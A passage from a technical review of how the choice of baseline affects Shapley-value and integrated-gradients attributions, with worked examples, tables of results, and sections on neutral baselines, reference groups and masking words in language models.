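| $x_q$ | 0 | 0 | $-w$ | $-3w$ |
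| both | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ | $6w$ |

With the baseline (2, 3), the two variables share the single dividend, so each has a Shapley value of $w/2$. With the baseline (1, 1), $x_p$ gets $-4w + 3w = -w$, and $x_q$ gets $-3w + 3w = 0$. Ren and colleagues call the second pair of Shapley values incorrect.

Both pairs satisfy all the axioms of the Shapley value. The first pair adds up to $w - 0 = w$ and the second to $w - 2w = -w$, as efficiency requires. Symmetry requires equal credit under the first baseline, where either variable alone leaves the output at zero. It does not apply under the second, where $x_p$ alone gives $-2w$ and $x_q$ alone gives $-w$. Neither variable is a dummy under either baseline. The zero for $x_q$ again comes from two effects that cancel, $-3w$ if $x_q$ arrives first and $3w$ if it arrives second.

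The two sets of attributions explain different changes in the output. If $w$ is positive, the output at (3, 4) is higher than at (2, 3) and lower than at (1, 1), so the attributions should have totals with opposite signs. The "correct" baseline would give a false answer to someone asking why the output is lower at (3, 4) than at (1, 1). Calling (1, 1) wrong requires a standard from outside the axioms, and Ren and colleagues use the number of interactions.

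This standard requires more than a neutral output at the baseline. The output is also zero at (2, 1), because the first factor is zero there, so an analyst who only looked for a baseline with an output of zero could not choose between (2, 1) and (2, 3). The attributions have the same total with either baseline, but with (2, 1), $x_p$ gets $-w/2$ and $x_q$ gets $3w/2$. Counting interactions distinguishes the two baselines, since (2, 1) has one wrong value and produces two interactions, $-2w$ for $x_p$ and $3w$ for the pair.

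### The simplest explanation

For a trained network nobody knows $\delta$, and the network is unlikely to be a product in the first place. Ren and colleagues therefore define the optimal baseline by its result:

$$b^* = \arg\min_{b} \sum_{x} \bigl|\{S \subseteq N : |I(S)| > \tau\}\bigr|.$$

For each input $x$ in the data, the analyst computes the dividends $I(S)$ with the baseline $b$ and counts those whose absolute value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then adds up the counts. The optimal baseline gives the smallest total. The threshold allows for small errors. In the two-variable example, the baseline (2.01, 3.01) creates four interactions, but the one between both variables has an effect of about $0.98w$ and the others are all below $0.01w$.

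Ren and colleagues justify this definition with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is the best. The function $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4 - 1)$ has two terms, but multiplying out the bracket gives $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3x_4 - 1.5x_3$, which has three. The two forms are algebraically equivalent, so Ren and colleagues choose the one with two terms because it is simpler. The corresponding baseline is 1 for $x_4$ and 0 for the other variables. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), this baseline leaves one interaction, between $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an effect of 3.2. A baseline of 0 for every variable leaves three interactions, with effects of 3.2, −1.5 and 1.5, and gives $x_4$ an attribution of 0.75 instead of 0.

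The definition has an advantage over the zero baseline because it does not depend on the units. If a plant's growth is proportional to the amount of light and to the number of degrees above 5 °C, a baseline of 5 °C and no light leaves a single interaction, whichever temperature scale the analyst uses.

Occam's razor, however, is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same facts. Changing the baseline changes the facts, because the interactions reproduce the outputs on the masked inputs, which depend on the baseline. In the two-variable example, the function is evaluated at (2, 3), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4) with one baseline and at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 4) with the other, so the two sets share only the complete input, (3, 4).

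For a product this makes no difference. With the other variables fixed, its graph against any one variable is a straight line, so the outputs at the four corners of either rectangle determine the function everywhere. Both lists of interactions then describe the same function, and the shorter one is the better description. A neural network, however, can curve in any way between the corners. Lists computed from two baselines describe different parts of its behaviour, so a short list from one does not show that a longer list from the other is wrong.

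As further support, Ren and colleagues compared the interactions in an ordinary image with those in white noise, assuming that noise contains less information for the network to use. The average interaction strength was 5.53 in the image and 0.23 in the noise. This makes it plausible that strong interactions indicate content that the network recognises. But the definition of the optimal baseline also requires the converse, that a baseline with few interactions has removed the content, and comparing an image with noise cannot establish that.

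### What masking leaves behind in images

Ren and colleagues also propose a measure, $R$, that applies to any way of masking, including methods that draw replacement values from the data. $R$ is the strength of the interactions in the masked image, both those that survived the masking and those that it created, divided by the strength of the interactions in the original image. An $R$ of 0 would mean that masking had removed every interaction, and an $R$ above 1 would mean that the masked image had stronger interactions than the original.

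They calculated $R$ on 20 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 20 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The last row is for their own baseline, which they found by training.

| Way of masking | $R$ on MNIST | $R$ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |
| Mean baseline | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blurring | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
| Conditional method | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Learned baseline | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |

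The learned baseline has the lowest $R$ on both collections, by a much larger margin on the photographs. The zero baseline has the highest $R$ on the digits, where the masked images have stronger interactions than the originals. This is surprising because the background of these images is already black.

Ren and colleagues' claim that the conditional method does a bit better than the other existing ones is true only of the photographs. On the digits, the mean baseline, which uses one fixed grey value per pixel, scored 0.3043 and did better than the conditional method, which chooses values to fit the visible part of the image and scored 0.3780. With 20 images and no margins of error, it is hard to know whether this difference would hold in a larger sample. The difference between 0.1211 and 0.4027 on the photographs is more convincing.

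But $R$ cannot test the theory behind it. Ren and colleagues trained their baseline to weaken extra interactions, and $R$ measures the strength of interactions, so a low $R$ shows that the training worked. A low $R$ would be evidence that the baseline represents absence only if weak interactions and absence were the same thing.

### Whether few interactions mean absence

A baseline that removes nothing from the input produces the fewest possible interactions. If $b = x$, every masked input is identical to the original, so the output never changes and every interaction except the constant is zero. The Shapley values are also all zero, so the explanation is empty.

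The same baseline must therefore serve many inputs. Summing over the data ensures this only if the analyst cannot choose a new $b$ for each $x$. In a table that compares masking methods, Ren and colleagues describe their own as suitable both for baselines shared by all inputs and for baselines that differ between inputs. But their definition requires a shared baseline, because if baselines were free to differ, minimising the count would always lead back to $b = x$.

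Sharing a baseline does not fully remove the problem, because a variable takes part in no interaction when it equals its baseline. A value that occurs often in the data therefore has an advantage as a baseline, whether or not it represents absence. For example, let $f = x_1x_2$, where each variable is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Setting either variable to 0 makes the product zero, so (0, 0) is the correct baseline according to the theorem. The table compares this baseline with (1, 1) and omits the constant.

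| Input | Probability | Interactions, baseline (0, 0) | Interactions, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | $2p(1-p)$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 3 |

The three interactions in the last row are −1 for each variable and 1 for the pair. The expected number of interactions per input is $p^2$ for the baseline (0, 0) and $2p(1-p) + 3(1-p)^2$ for (1, 1). At $p = 0.7$, these are 0.49 and 0.69, so (0, 0) is optimal. At $p = 0.9$, they are 0.81 and 0.21, so (1, 1) is optimal. The two are equal at $p = 0.75$, and no other pair of baseline values gives fewer expected interactions than both.

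Both cases use the same function with different data. At $p = 0.9$, the baseline that minimises the count is not the correct one according to the theorem. The two baselines are the same only if inputs that activate the product are uncommon enough.

Ren and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they choose the correct baselines for artificial functions. They treat the active state of an interaction as "the most infrequent state" and choose the baseline that switches it off. This is reasonable for a bird's head at one place in a photograph, since few photographs have one there, but less safe for tabular data. In one of their own tests, each variable is 1 with probability 0.7, so the most common state of a pair is (1, 1), at 49%. At that probability, the baseline (0, 0) still gives fewer interactions, but not by much. For a product of three variables, the all-zero baseline keeps this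 advantage for longer, up to a probability of about 0.83.

The result also depends on whether the constant counts as an interaction. Ren and colleagues include it when they say the baseline (1, 1) turns $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ into four interactions, but leave it out when they compare the strength of different orders. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the constant is 0 for the baseline (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Under (1, 1), counting it adds one interaction to every input, which makes the expected total $(2-p)^2$. This is larger than $p^2$ for every $p$ below 1, so (0, 0) is always optimal and the disagreement with the theorem disappears.

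Including the constant in the total would avoid the dependence on $p$ here, but it creates a worse problem, because shifting the output can then change which baseline is optimal. If we subtract 1 from the output, the function becomes $x_1x_2 - 1$, and the constant is −1 for the baseline (0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). At $p = 0.7$, the totals are 1.49 and 0.69, so (1, 1) becomes optimal. The subtraction changes no marginal contribution and no Shapley value for a given baseline, yet it would change which baseline the analyst uses, and so all the attributions. It is therefore better to leave out the constant, even though the optimal baseline then still depends on $p$.

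For OR relationships, the baseline that produces the fewest interactions can be one that most people would describe as full presence. For example, a clinic's model might output 1 if a patient has at least one of two symptoms, each of which occurs independently in 60% of patients. The natural baseline, a patient with neither symptom (0, 0), produces one interaction for a patient with one symptom and three for a patient with both, an average of 1.56 per patient. The baseline (1, 1), a patient with both symptoms, produces one interaction for a patient with neither symptom and none for anyone else, an average of 0.16. If the constant term is also counted, (1, 1) still produces fewer on average, 1.16 compared with 1.56 for (0, 0).

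With that baseline, every patient whom the model flags gets an attribution of zero for both symptoms, because the model's output is already 1 at the baseline. Only healthy patients get informative attributions, of −1/2 for each missing symptom. These reasonably explain why the model did not flag someone, but a doctor is more likely to ask why it did.

The example applies the theory correctly. An OR relationship equals $1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$, and the product in this expression is 0 when either variable is 1. Ren and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an artificial function containing the term $\text{sigmoid}(-4x_1 - 4x_2 - 4x_3 + 2)$. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and here it exceeds 0.5 only when all three variables are 0, so they set the correct baseline of each variable to 1. Under their definition, the correct baseline is the value at which a variable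 stops the others from mattering. That value is usually what people mean by absence when the variable is in an AND relationship, but it is the opposite when the variable is in an OR relationship.

Variables that act alone raise a different difficulty. The credit model adds 0.1 points for every thousand dollars of income, so income has one interaction, of order 1, under any baseline that differs from the applicant's income. Without a threshold, baselines of zero and 60 thousand dollars therefore tie, although they gave an applicant who earns 40 thousand attributions of +4 and −2. With a threshold of one point, income no longer counts as an interaction for applicants within 10 thousand dollars of the baseline, so the optimal baseline is the middle of the 20-thousand-dollar band that contains the most applicants. That baseline may be a reasonable comparison, but it depends on the applicants'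 incomes, not on how the network represents a missing income. In a set of test functions from earlier research, Ren and colleagues do not assign a correct baseline to variables that act alone.

Finally, one variable may belong to several interactions that need different baselines. Ren and colleagues give an example, written here with numbered variables:

$$y = (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 3)(x_3 + 2) + (x_1 + 0.5)(x_4 - 3)(x_5 + 2) + x_6.$$

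The first product is zero when $x_1$ is 0.5, and the second is zero when $x_1$ is −0.5, so no single value makes both zero. If the other four variables in the products have their correct baselines, a baseline of 0.5 for $x_1$ leaves three interactions, one from the first product and two from the second. A baseline of −0.5 also leaves three, two from the first product and one from the second. Any other value leaves four. The two baselines are therefore equally good, and Ren and colleagues accept that a variable may have more than one optimal value "from different perspectives".

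The choice between them still matters for the attributions. Take an input with $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = x_4 = 4$ and $x_3 = x_5 = -1$, where the first product equals 1 and the second equals 2. Both products are zero at either baseline, so in both cases the first five variables share a total of 3:

| Baseline of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$, each | $x_4$ and $x_5$, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
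| −0.5 | 4/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A baseline of 0.5 makes $x_4$ and $x_5$ the most important variables, while a baseline of −0.5 gives $x_1$ twice as much credit as either of them. Both baselines leave the same number of interactions and account for the same difference in output, so neither simplicity nor efficiency gives a reason to prefer one.

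## Other rules for choosing a baseline

Ren and colleagues judge a baseline by how few interactions it leaves. Other researchers choose one based on the output it produces or the comparison the user wants to make. Some also change how they calculate attributions from the baseline.

### Neutral baselines

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, choose a baseline for which a classifier's output equals its decision threshold. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain layered neural networks.) If a lender approves every applicant whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, the neutrality value is 0.5, and the baseline must be an input for which the network outputs 0.5. The attributions then add up to the applicant's predicted probability minus 0.5, which is positive for an approval and negative for a refusal.

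An undecided output is not enough to identify the baseline. Suppose a logistic model computes the log odds of repayment as 0.1 times income minus 0.2 times debt, both in thousands of dollars. The log odds are zero, and the probability 0.5, whenever income is twice the debt, so infinitely many inputs are neutral. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the log odds are 2. Three neutral baselines divide them as follows:

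| Neutral baseline (income, debt) | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | 2 | 0 |
| (40, 20) | 0 | 2 |
| (60, 30) | −2 | 4 |

The three baselines disagree even about whether the applicant's income helped. Izzo and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which they call fairness. For a network with a single layer and weights $\theta_j$, a fair baseline has the form

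$$b_j(p) = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0 \\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if } \theta_j \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the data does not exceed. Every variable is then equally favourable by the standards of the data. The search starts at $p = 0$, where the output is lowest, and raises $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to the neutrality value.

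If incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 120 and debts between 0 and 50, the fair baselines are $(20 + 100p,\; 50 - 50p)$. Their log odds are $20p - 8$, which is zero at $p = 0.4$. The chosen baseline is therefore (60, 30), the last row of the table, where 60% of applicants have a higher income and 60% have a lower debt. The rule gives a single baseline, but neutrality doesn't require equal percentiles.

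As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the output moves continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so some $p$ must give the neutrality value. This proof assumes that each variable's distribution is continuous, which excludes yes-or-no variables.

In a network with several layers, raising one variable may increase the output for some inputs and reduce it for others, so $p$ no longer orders the baselines. Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output to find the inputs that would make each unit neutral. The number of baselines is the product of the widths of the hidden layers, so two hidden layers of 100 units need 10,000 baselines and three need a million. Different copies of the first-layer units then receive different values for the same absent variable, so $v(S)$ is no longer the network's output for any single input.

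The method was tested on 100 artificial data sets and a small sample of credit card records. Only the neutral baseline made the log odds shrink steadily to zero on both kinds of data as the most credited variables were removed. But the final zero is guaranteed, because replacing every variable leaves the neutral input, whose log odds are zero. A more independent test replaced the most credited variables with their averages and retrained the model. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, but on the artificial data it did worse than both the zero baseline and values drawn from the data.

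A network's output can be exactly on the decision threshold even when the input is informative. For example, an applicant with a very high income and a very high debt can score at the threshold because strong reasons for and against approval cancel.

### Reference groups

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values*, base the choice of baseline on the user's question. They draw on psychological research on contrastive explanation, in which people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The analyst chooses a group of reference cases, computes the baseline Shapley values with each case as the baseline, and averages them. If the group is the whole data set, this is the marginal averaging described earlier.

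Suppose the same lender refuses an applicant with an income of 75 and a debt of 40, whose log odds are −0.5. Incomes and debts have the same spread as before and are independent. The model is linear in log odds, so each attribution depends only on the group's averages:

| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 70 | 25 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
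| Approved applicants | 81 | 19.5 | −0.6 | −4.1 |

The first row shows why this applicant scored below the average applicant. The applicant's income of 75 counts in their favour because it is above average. The second row shows what separates the applicant from people who got a loan, and there the same income counts against the applicant. A refused applicant probably wants the second comparison, while a bank studying all its applicants may want the first.

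*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the usual Shapley explanation as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. It notes that there may be no case with that output. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 could have an average output of 0.6, which no individual case would have. With a reference group, each comparison is with a real case.

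Merrick and Taly also show how the group affects an audit for discrimination. In their example, a moving company's model recommends only men who lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The table shows explanations of the model's recommendation of a man who lifts well. The first and last rows are from the paper, and the other two follow from the same figures.

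| Reference group | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two requirements identically, but when the baseline is all applicants, being male gets a ninth as much credit as lifting well, because most applicants are male. The 0.05 attributed to being male is the average of 0.5 against each woman and zero against everyone else. Keeping the separate attributions would show this. Merrick and Taly also use them to calculate confidence intervals, which matter when the analyst samples only a few references.

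The freedom to choose the group is also a weakness. A company that compared men only with other men would attribute nothing to being male, however its model used sex. Choosing a sensible group also does not make the masked inputs realistic, since each one still combines values from two people.

### Integrated gradients and their baseline

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also need a baseline. The attribution of variable $i$ is

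$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with $x_i$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and multiplying by $x_i - b_i$ turns the average into a change in output. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, as they do for baseline Shapley.

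Baseline Shapley switches variables from $b_i$ to $x_i$ one at a time and averages over all orders, whereas integrated gradients moves all the variables together. Sarpong and Commey identify the result of integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule from separate players to continuous quantities.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that the two methods agree for sums of functions of one variable and for products of different variables. They can differ for $x_1x_2^2$. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), baseline Shapley gives each variable 1/2, while integrated gradients give 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. Here, baseline Shapley evaluates the function only where each variable is 0 or 1. The square does not affect its attributions because $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$ at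 those values.

The methods also differ for the maximum of two variables. At (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first variable, which is larger all along the line between the baseline and the input. Baseline Shapley gives the second variable 0.5, because on its own it would have produced an output of 1. In small simulations with neural networks, Feng and colleagues found no very large differences between the methods. They recommend baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works with decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

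Changing the route from the baseline to the input does not remove the dependence on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored ordinary integrated gradients on 500 photographs using DiffID, a measure where higher is better. It scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce this dependence by using more than one baseline. The best known, expected gradients, averages the attributions over baselines drawn from the data.

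In *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) take their baselines from the Shapley calculation. Each baseline keeps the actual values of a random set of variables, often patches of an image, and gives the rest default values. They compute integrated gradients from each baseline to the full input and average the results. They aim to recover the relative sizes of the Shapley values with less computation.

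One of their arguments for using several baselines involves the function $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. They suggest that choosing any one of these as the baseline could introduce bias. But when a function has only one variable, that variable gets the whole difference $f(x) - f(b)$, which is the same for all three baselines because $f(b)$ is zero at each. The choice among neutral points matters only when two or more variables share the credit, as in the lender's model.

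The published algorithm also samples set sizes with the wrong probabilities. Shapley's formula gives every set size the same total weight, but the algorithm chooses each size in proportion to the weight of a single set of that size, which is much larger for nearly empty and nearly complete sets. With 12 players, about 89% of its baselines would have either no players present or all but one. The accompanying proof assumes that all sizes are equally likely, so it does not cover the algorithm as printed.

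In small maze games with 12 or 20 players, Liu and colleagues found that their method ranked the players closer to their true Shapley value order than integrated gradients did with a random, zero or mean baseline. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels their method credited most had about the same effect as removing those credited most with a zero or mean baseline. They still conclude that their explanations are better, partly because the highlighted areas follow the outline of a bird more closely, but the pixel test does not support this. Their method also doesn't remove the need to choose a baseline, since someone has to supply the default values.

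### Adding several variables at a time

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) combine baseline Shapley and integrated gradients in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*. Their method puts the variables in a random order and switches them from the baseline to their actual values in groups of $m$. It uses integrated gradients within each group and averages the results over many orders. With $m = 1$ the method is baseline Shapley, and with all the variables in one group it is integrated gradients. They prove that eight axioms, including efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, hold for every group size.

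Grouping speeds up the computation. For ResNet50, an image network, one random order took 696 seconds with baseline Shapley and 0.23 seconds with eight groups. On small pictures of clothing, Schut and colleagues compared the grouped results with baseline Shapley averaged over 10,000 orders. With at least eight groups, the error was close to zero. With one group, which is integrated gradients, the relative squared error was above 1.1, worse than the 1.0 for a blank map. They could not run an equally thorough check on large photographs.

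They then removed pixels in order of credit and averaged the network's probability for the class as it fell, so lower scores are better. On three networks, their method scored 0.057, 0.014 and 0.023, compared with 0.216, 0.060 and 0.118 for integrated gradients. These tests used a zero baseline both to calculate the attributions and to remove the pixels. In a further experiment on ResNet50, Schut and colleagues varied the two separately. The average scores for their method were:

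| Baseline for the attributions | Pixels replaced by black | White | Zero | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Zero | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

"Zero" here means the average colour. In every column, the baseline that matches the test scores best. The black baseline does very well when the test turns pixels black but poorly when it turns them white. In the white test, integrated gradients from the black baseline scored 0.080. Random noise is the safest choice if the test is not known in advance, but these scores have the same circularity as the pixel-removal tests described earlier.

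The experiment also included a photograph of a toucan. All five baseline images gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5%, yet their attribution maps looked different. So for a network with many classes, a low output for the class in question is as weak a guide to choosing a baseline as an output of 0.5 was for the lender. Schut and colleagues concede that in many cases no single baseline is neutral.

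### Whether one baseline can be right

These rules rest on two different views of what a baseline is for. Ren and colleagues want it to represent absence. In the bird example, if the blurred forehead still helps the network, the forehead is not fully absent and its marginal contribution is too small. Someone who asks how much the forehead mattered is not asking about a particular replacement, and has good reason to want the remaining information removed. Telling them which blur the analyst used does not correct the forehead's marginal contribution.

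Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view in their taxonomy of additive attribution. An attribution divides the difference between two outputs, so it should change when one of them changes. On this view, the conflicting attributions that different baselines gave for $x_1x_2$ earlier are each correct for its own comparison. They write that "baseline dependence is the correct behaviour" unless the researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only valid one.

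They propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. The third item is the baseline or, if there are several, their distribution and the number of samples. The others include the exact output, the grouping of variables, the value function, the sampling method and random seeds, and the known ways the method can fail. Stiller and colleagues also advise reporting the baseline.

The view that choosing a baseline means choosing a question works best where there are natural comparisons. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes the question clear, but that a "null" state of a changing physical system is ambiguous. Weather, for example, is never absent, but a forecaster can compare a forecast with the usual weather for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecasting system.

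A baseline can be a poor choice even when it is clearly reported. Sarpong and Commey themselves call the zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs" and prefer a blurred or average image. If changing the baseline only changed the question being asked, a clearly reported black image could not be wrong. Their advice makes sense only if some baselines represent what the user means worse than others, which is close to what Ren and colleagues believe. The mathematics supports Sarpong and Commey's narrower point that no baseline is correct for every purpose. A baseline with few interactions can therefore be one of several useful comparisons, provided the analyst says what it is.

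### An audit with human reviewers

If the choice of baseline depends on what people want to know, it makes sense to test the explanations on people. In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, credit, income, home loans and card fraud. Participants saw the case's data, a model's risk score, and a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

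The study compared eight ways of filling in absent variables. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Source of the replacement values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
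| Whole rows of the data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each variable drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Rows similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Several still made participants more confident, most clearly the mean baseline, similar rows and altered cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to trust a model more without making better decisions. The zero baseline also lengthened the typical review by about 16%.

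The standard measures did not predict which explanations people would find useful. The zero baseline had the best score for removing variables, yet participants rated its explanations the most confusing. Of the eight baselines, the one that used cases with chosen model outputs was the closest to Merrick and Taly's reference groups. It produced the most concentrated attributions and the best score for adding variables back, but participants also found its explanations confusing. The clearest explanations came from drawing each variable separately, which ignores every correlation in the data and so can create very unrealistic cases. Across all the reviews, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer variables were associated with lower confidence.

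Most participants were not professional analysts, and the study covered only tabular data. The screen was the same for all eight methods, so participants apparently could not tell whether a bar compared the case with zero, the average or a selected group. An explanation relative to a selected group may well confuse someone who does not know which group it is. The audit therefore does not show whether stating the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, would help people use the attributions.

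## Baselines for words and hidden features

In a table or photograph, an absent input is replaced with a number. Words have no zero or average, so a researcher who wants to hide one must first decide where in the language model to do it. The model splits text into tokens and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Attention layers then combine information across tokens. Researchers can hide a word at any of these stages.

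### Four ways to hide a word

Take the sentence "The food was not bad", with one token per word, and suppose that "not" is absent.

Deleting "not" from "The food was not bad" leaves "The food was bad", which is fluent English but a complaint, and the model will score it as one. Deletion also moves "bad" from fifth place to fourth, so any change in the output combines the effect of removing "not" with the effect of shifting the words after it.

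Token replacement puts a special token where "not" was, so "bad" stays in fifth place. The token's effect depends on how the model was trained. The language model BERT learned by guessing hidden words, most of them marked by a mask token. For BERT, the token signals a gap to fill from the surrounding words, which is closer to conditional averaging than to a blank. BERT's training hid only about 12% of tokens this way, whereas Shapley values require outputs for sentences with nearly every word hidden. Models that write text by predicting the next token, such as Llama, usually have no trained mask token. They may have a padding token, which brings short texts up to a common length, but the software normally makes the model ignore it. If a researcher uses it as visible filler, the model receives an embedding that training may hardly have changed.

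In embedding replacement, the model first looks up the embedding of each word, and the researcher then overwrites the one for "not" with a baseline embedding $b$ before the other layers run. If $b$ is the mask token's embedding, the result is the same as replacing "not" with the mask token. But $b$ can be any list of numbers, so a researcher could also learn it by gradual adjustment, which is impossible with a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

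The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues on interactions shared between networks works through this procedure for a six-token proverb. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT model and 1,024 in the larger one, and the six tokens give 64 masked versions to run. They suggest that $b$ could be the embedding of the marker that opens every BERT input. Masking all six tokens would then turn the proverb into a row of opening markers, which does not resemble ordinary text.

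Attention masking needs no filler. When "bad" collects information from the sentence, word $j$ receives the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $s_j$ is a score for how relevant word $j$ is. Setting the score of "not" to minus infinity makes its weight zero. If "not" had 40% of the weight, the other words now share all of it in their old proportions. The researcher has to do this in every layer, because after the first one the other words already carry information from "not". The result is the same as deletion, except that the remaining words keep their places, numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5. The model may not have met such gaps in training. If all five words are absent, some other token has to remain, such as an opening marker, because the weights are otherwise undefined.

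The formula also shows why a word with an embedding of zeros still affects the output. In an attention layer without bias terms, a vector of zeros has a score of 0, and $e^0 = 1$. If the other four words also score 0, the zero vector gets a fifth of the attention weight and reduces their contribution. BERT adds a position embedding to the word embedding and rescales the sum before the first attention layer, so the vector that reaches that layer is no longer all zeros.

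### Fixed baselines in hidden layers

In their 2026 study of sparse interactions, Zhang and colleagues replaced every token of an absent phrase with a baseline embedding, which they describe as "a no-information state". But the number of baseline embeddings still reveals how many tokens the phrase had.

For images, Zhang and colleagues masked the output of an early layer instead of the pixels. This output is a grid. Each position holds one number per channel, and each channel detects some local pattern. In the image network VGG-16, the grid is 112 by 112 with 128 channels. They trimmed the edges and divided the rest into 25 blocks of 22 by 22 positions. To mask a block, they wrote the same baseline vector, with one number per channel, into all 484 positions.

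The numbers in this layer have just passed through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This is an advantage because zero then means that a channel did not detect its pattern, whereas a zero pixel is usually black.

Masking a hidden layer also has a drawback, because it doesn't remove all the information from a masked block. Each position in this layer of VGG-16 depends on an area of 14 by 14 pixels, so positions just outside the block still carry information from as far as six pixels inside its edge. The block covers 44 by 44 pixels, so if all the surrounding blocks are visible, nearly half of its pixels still affect what the later layers receive.

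The third kind of input was a point cloud, a 3D object represented by points on its surface. To mask a motorbike's front wheel, Zhang and colleagues moved all the wheel's points to the centre of the whole cloud. Their network, PointNet, keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points, so the masked wheel has no more effect than a single point in the middle of the motorbike. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* moved each masked cluster of points to the cluster's own centre, which removes the cluster's shape but keeps its location.

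These baselines appear to be fixed rather than learned. Zhang and colleagues call the image vector fixed, give no objective for learning any of the three baselines, and optimise only the strengths of the interactions. *Towards the Dynamics*, which they follow for image masking, used zero in every channel, BERT's mask token for text and the average coordinates of each cluster. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues also used fixed values, including blank patches for handwritten digits.

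The group that proposed learning the optimal baseline did not use learned baselines in these later studies, although *Towards the Dynamics* lists the method among the group's results. This makes the evidence for sparse interactions somewhat stronger, since nobody had tuned the baselines to reduce the number of interactions. However, these studies provide no evidence about how well learned baselines work.

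### A network built around its baseline

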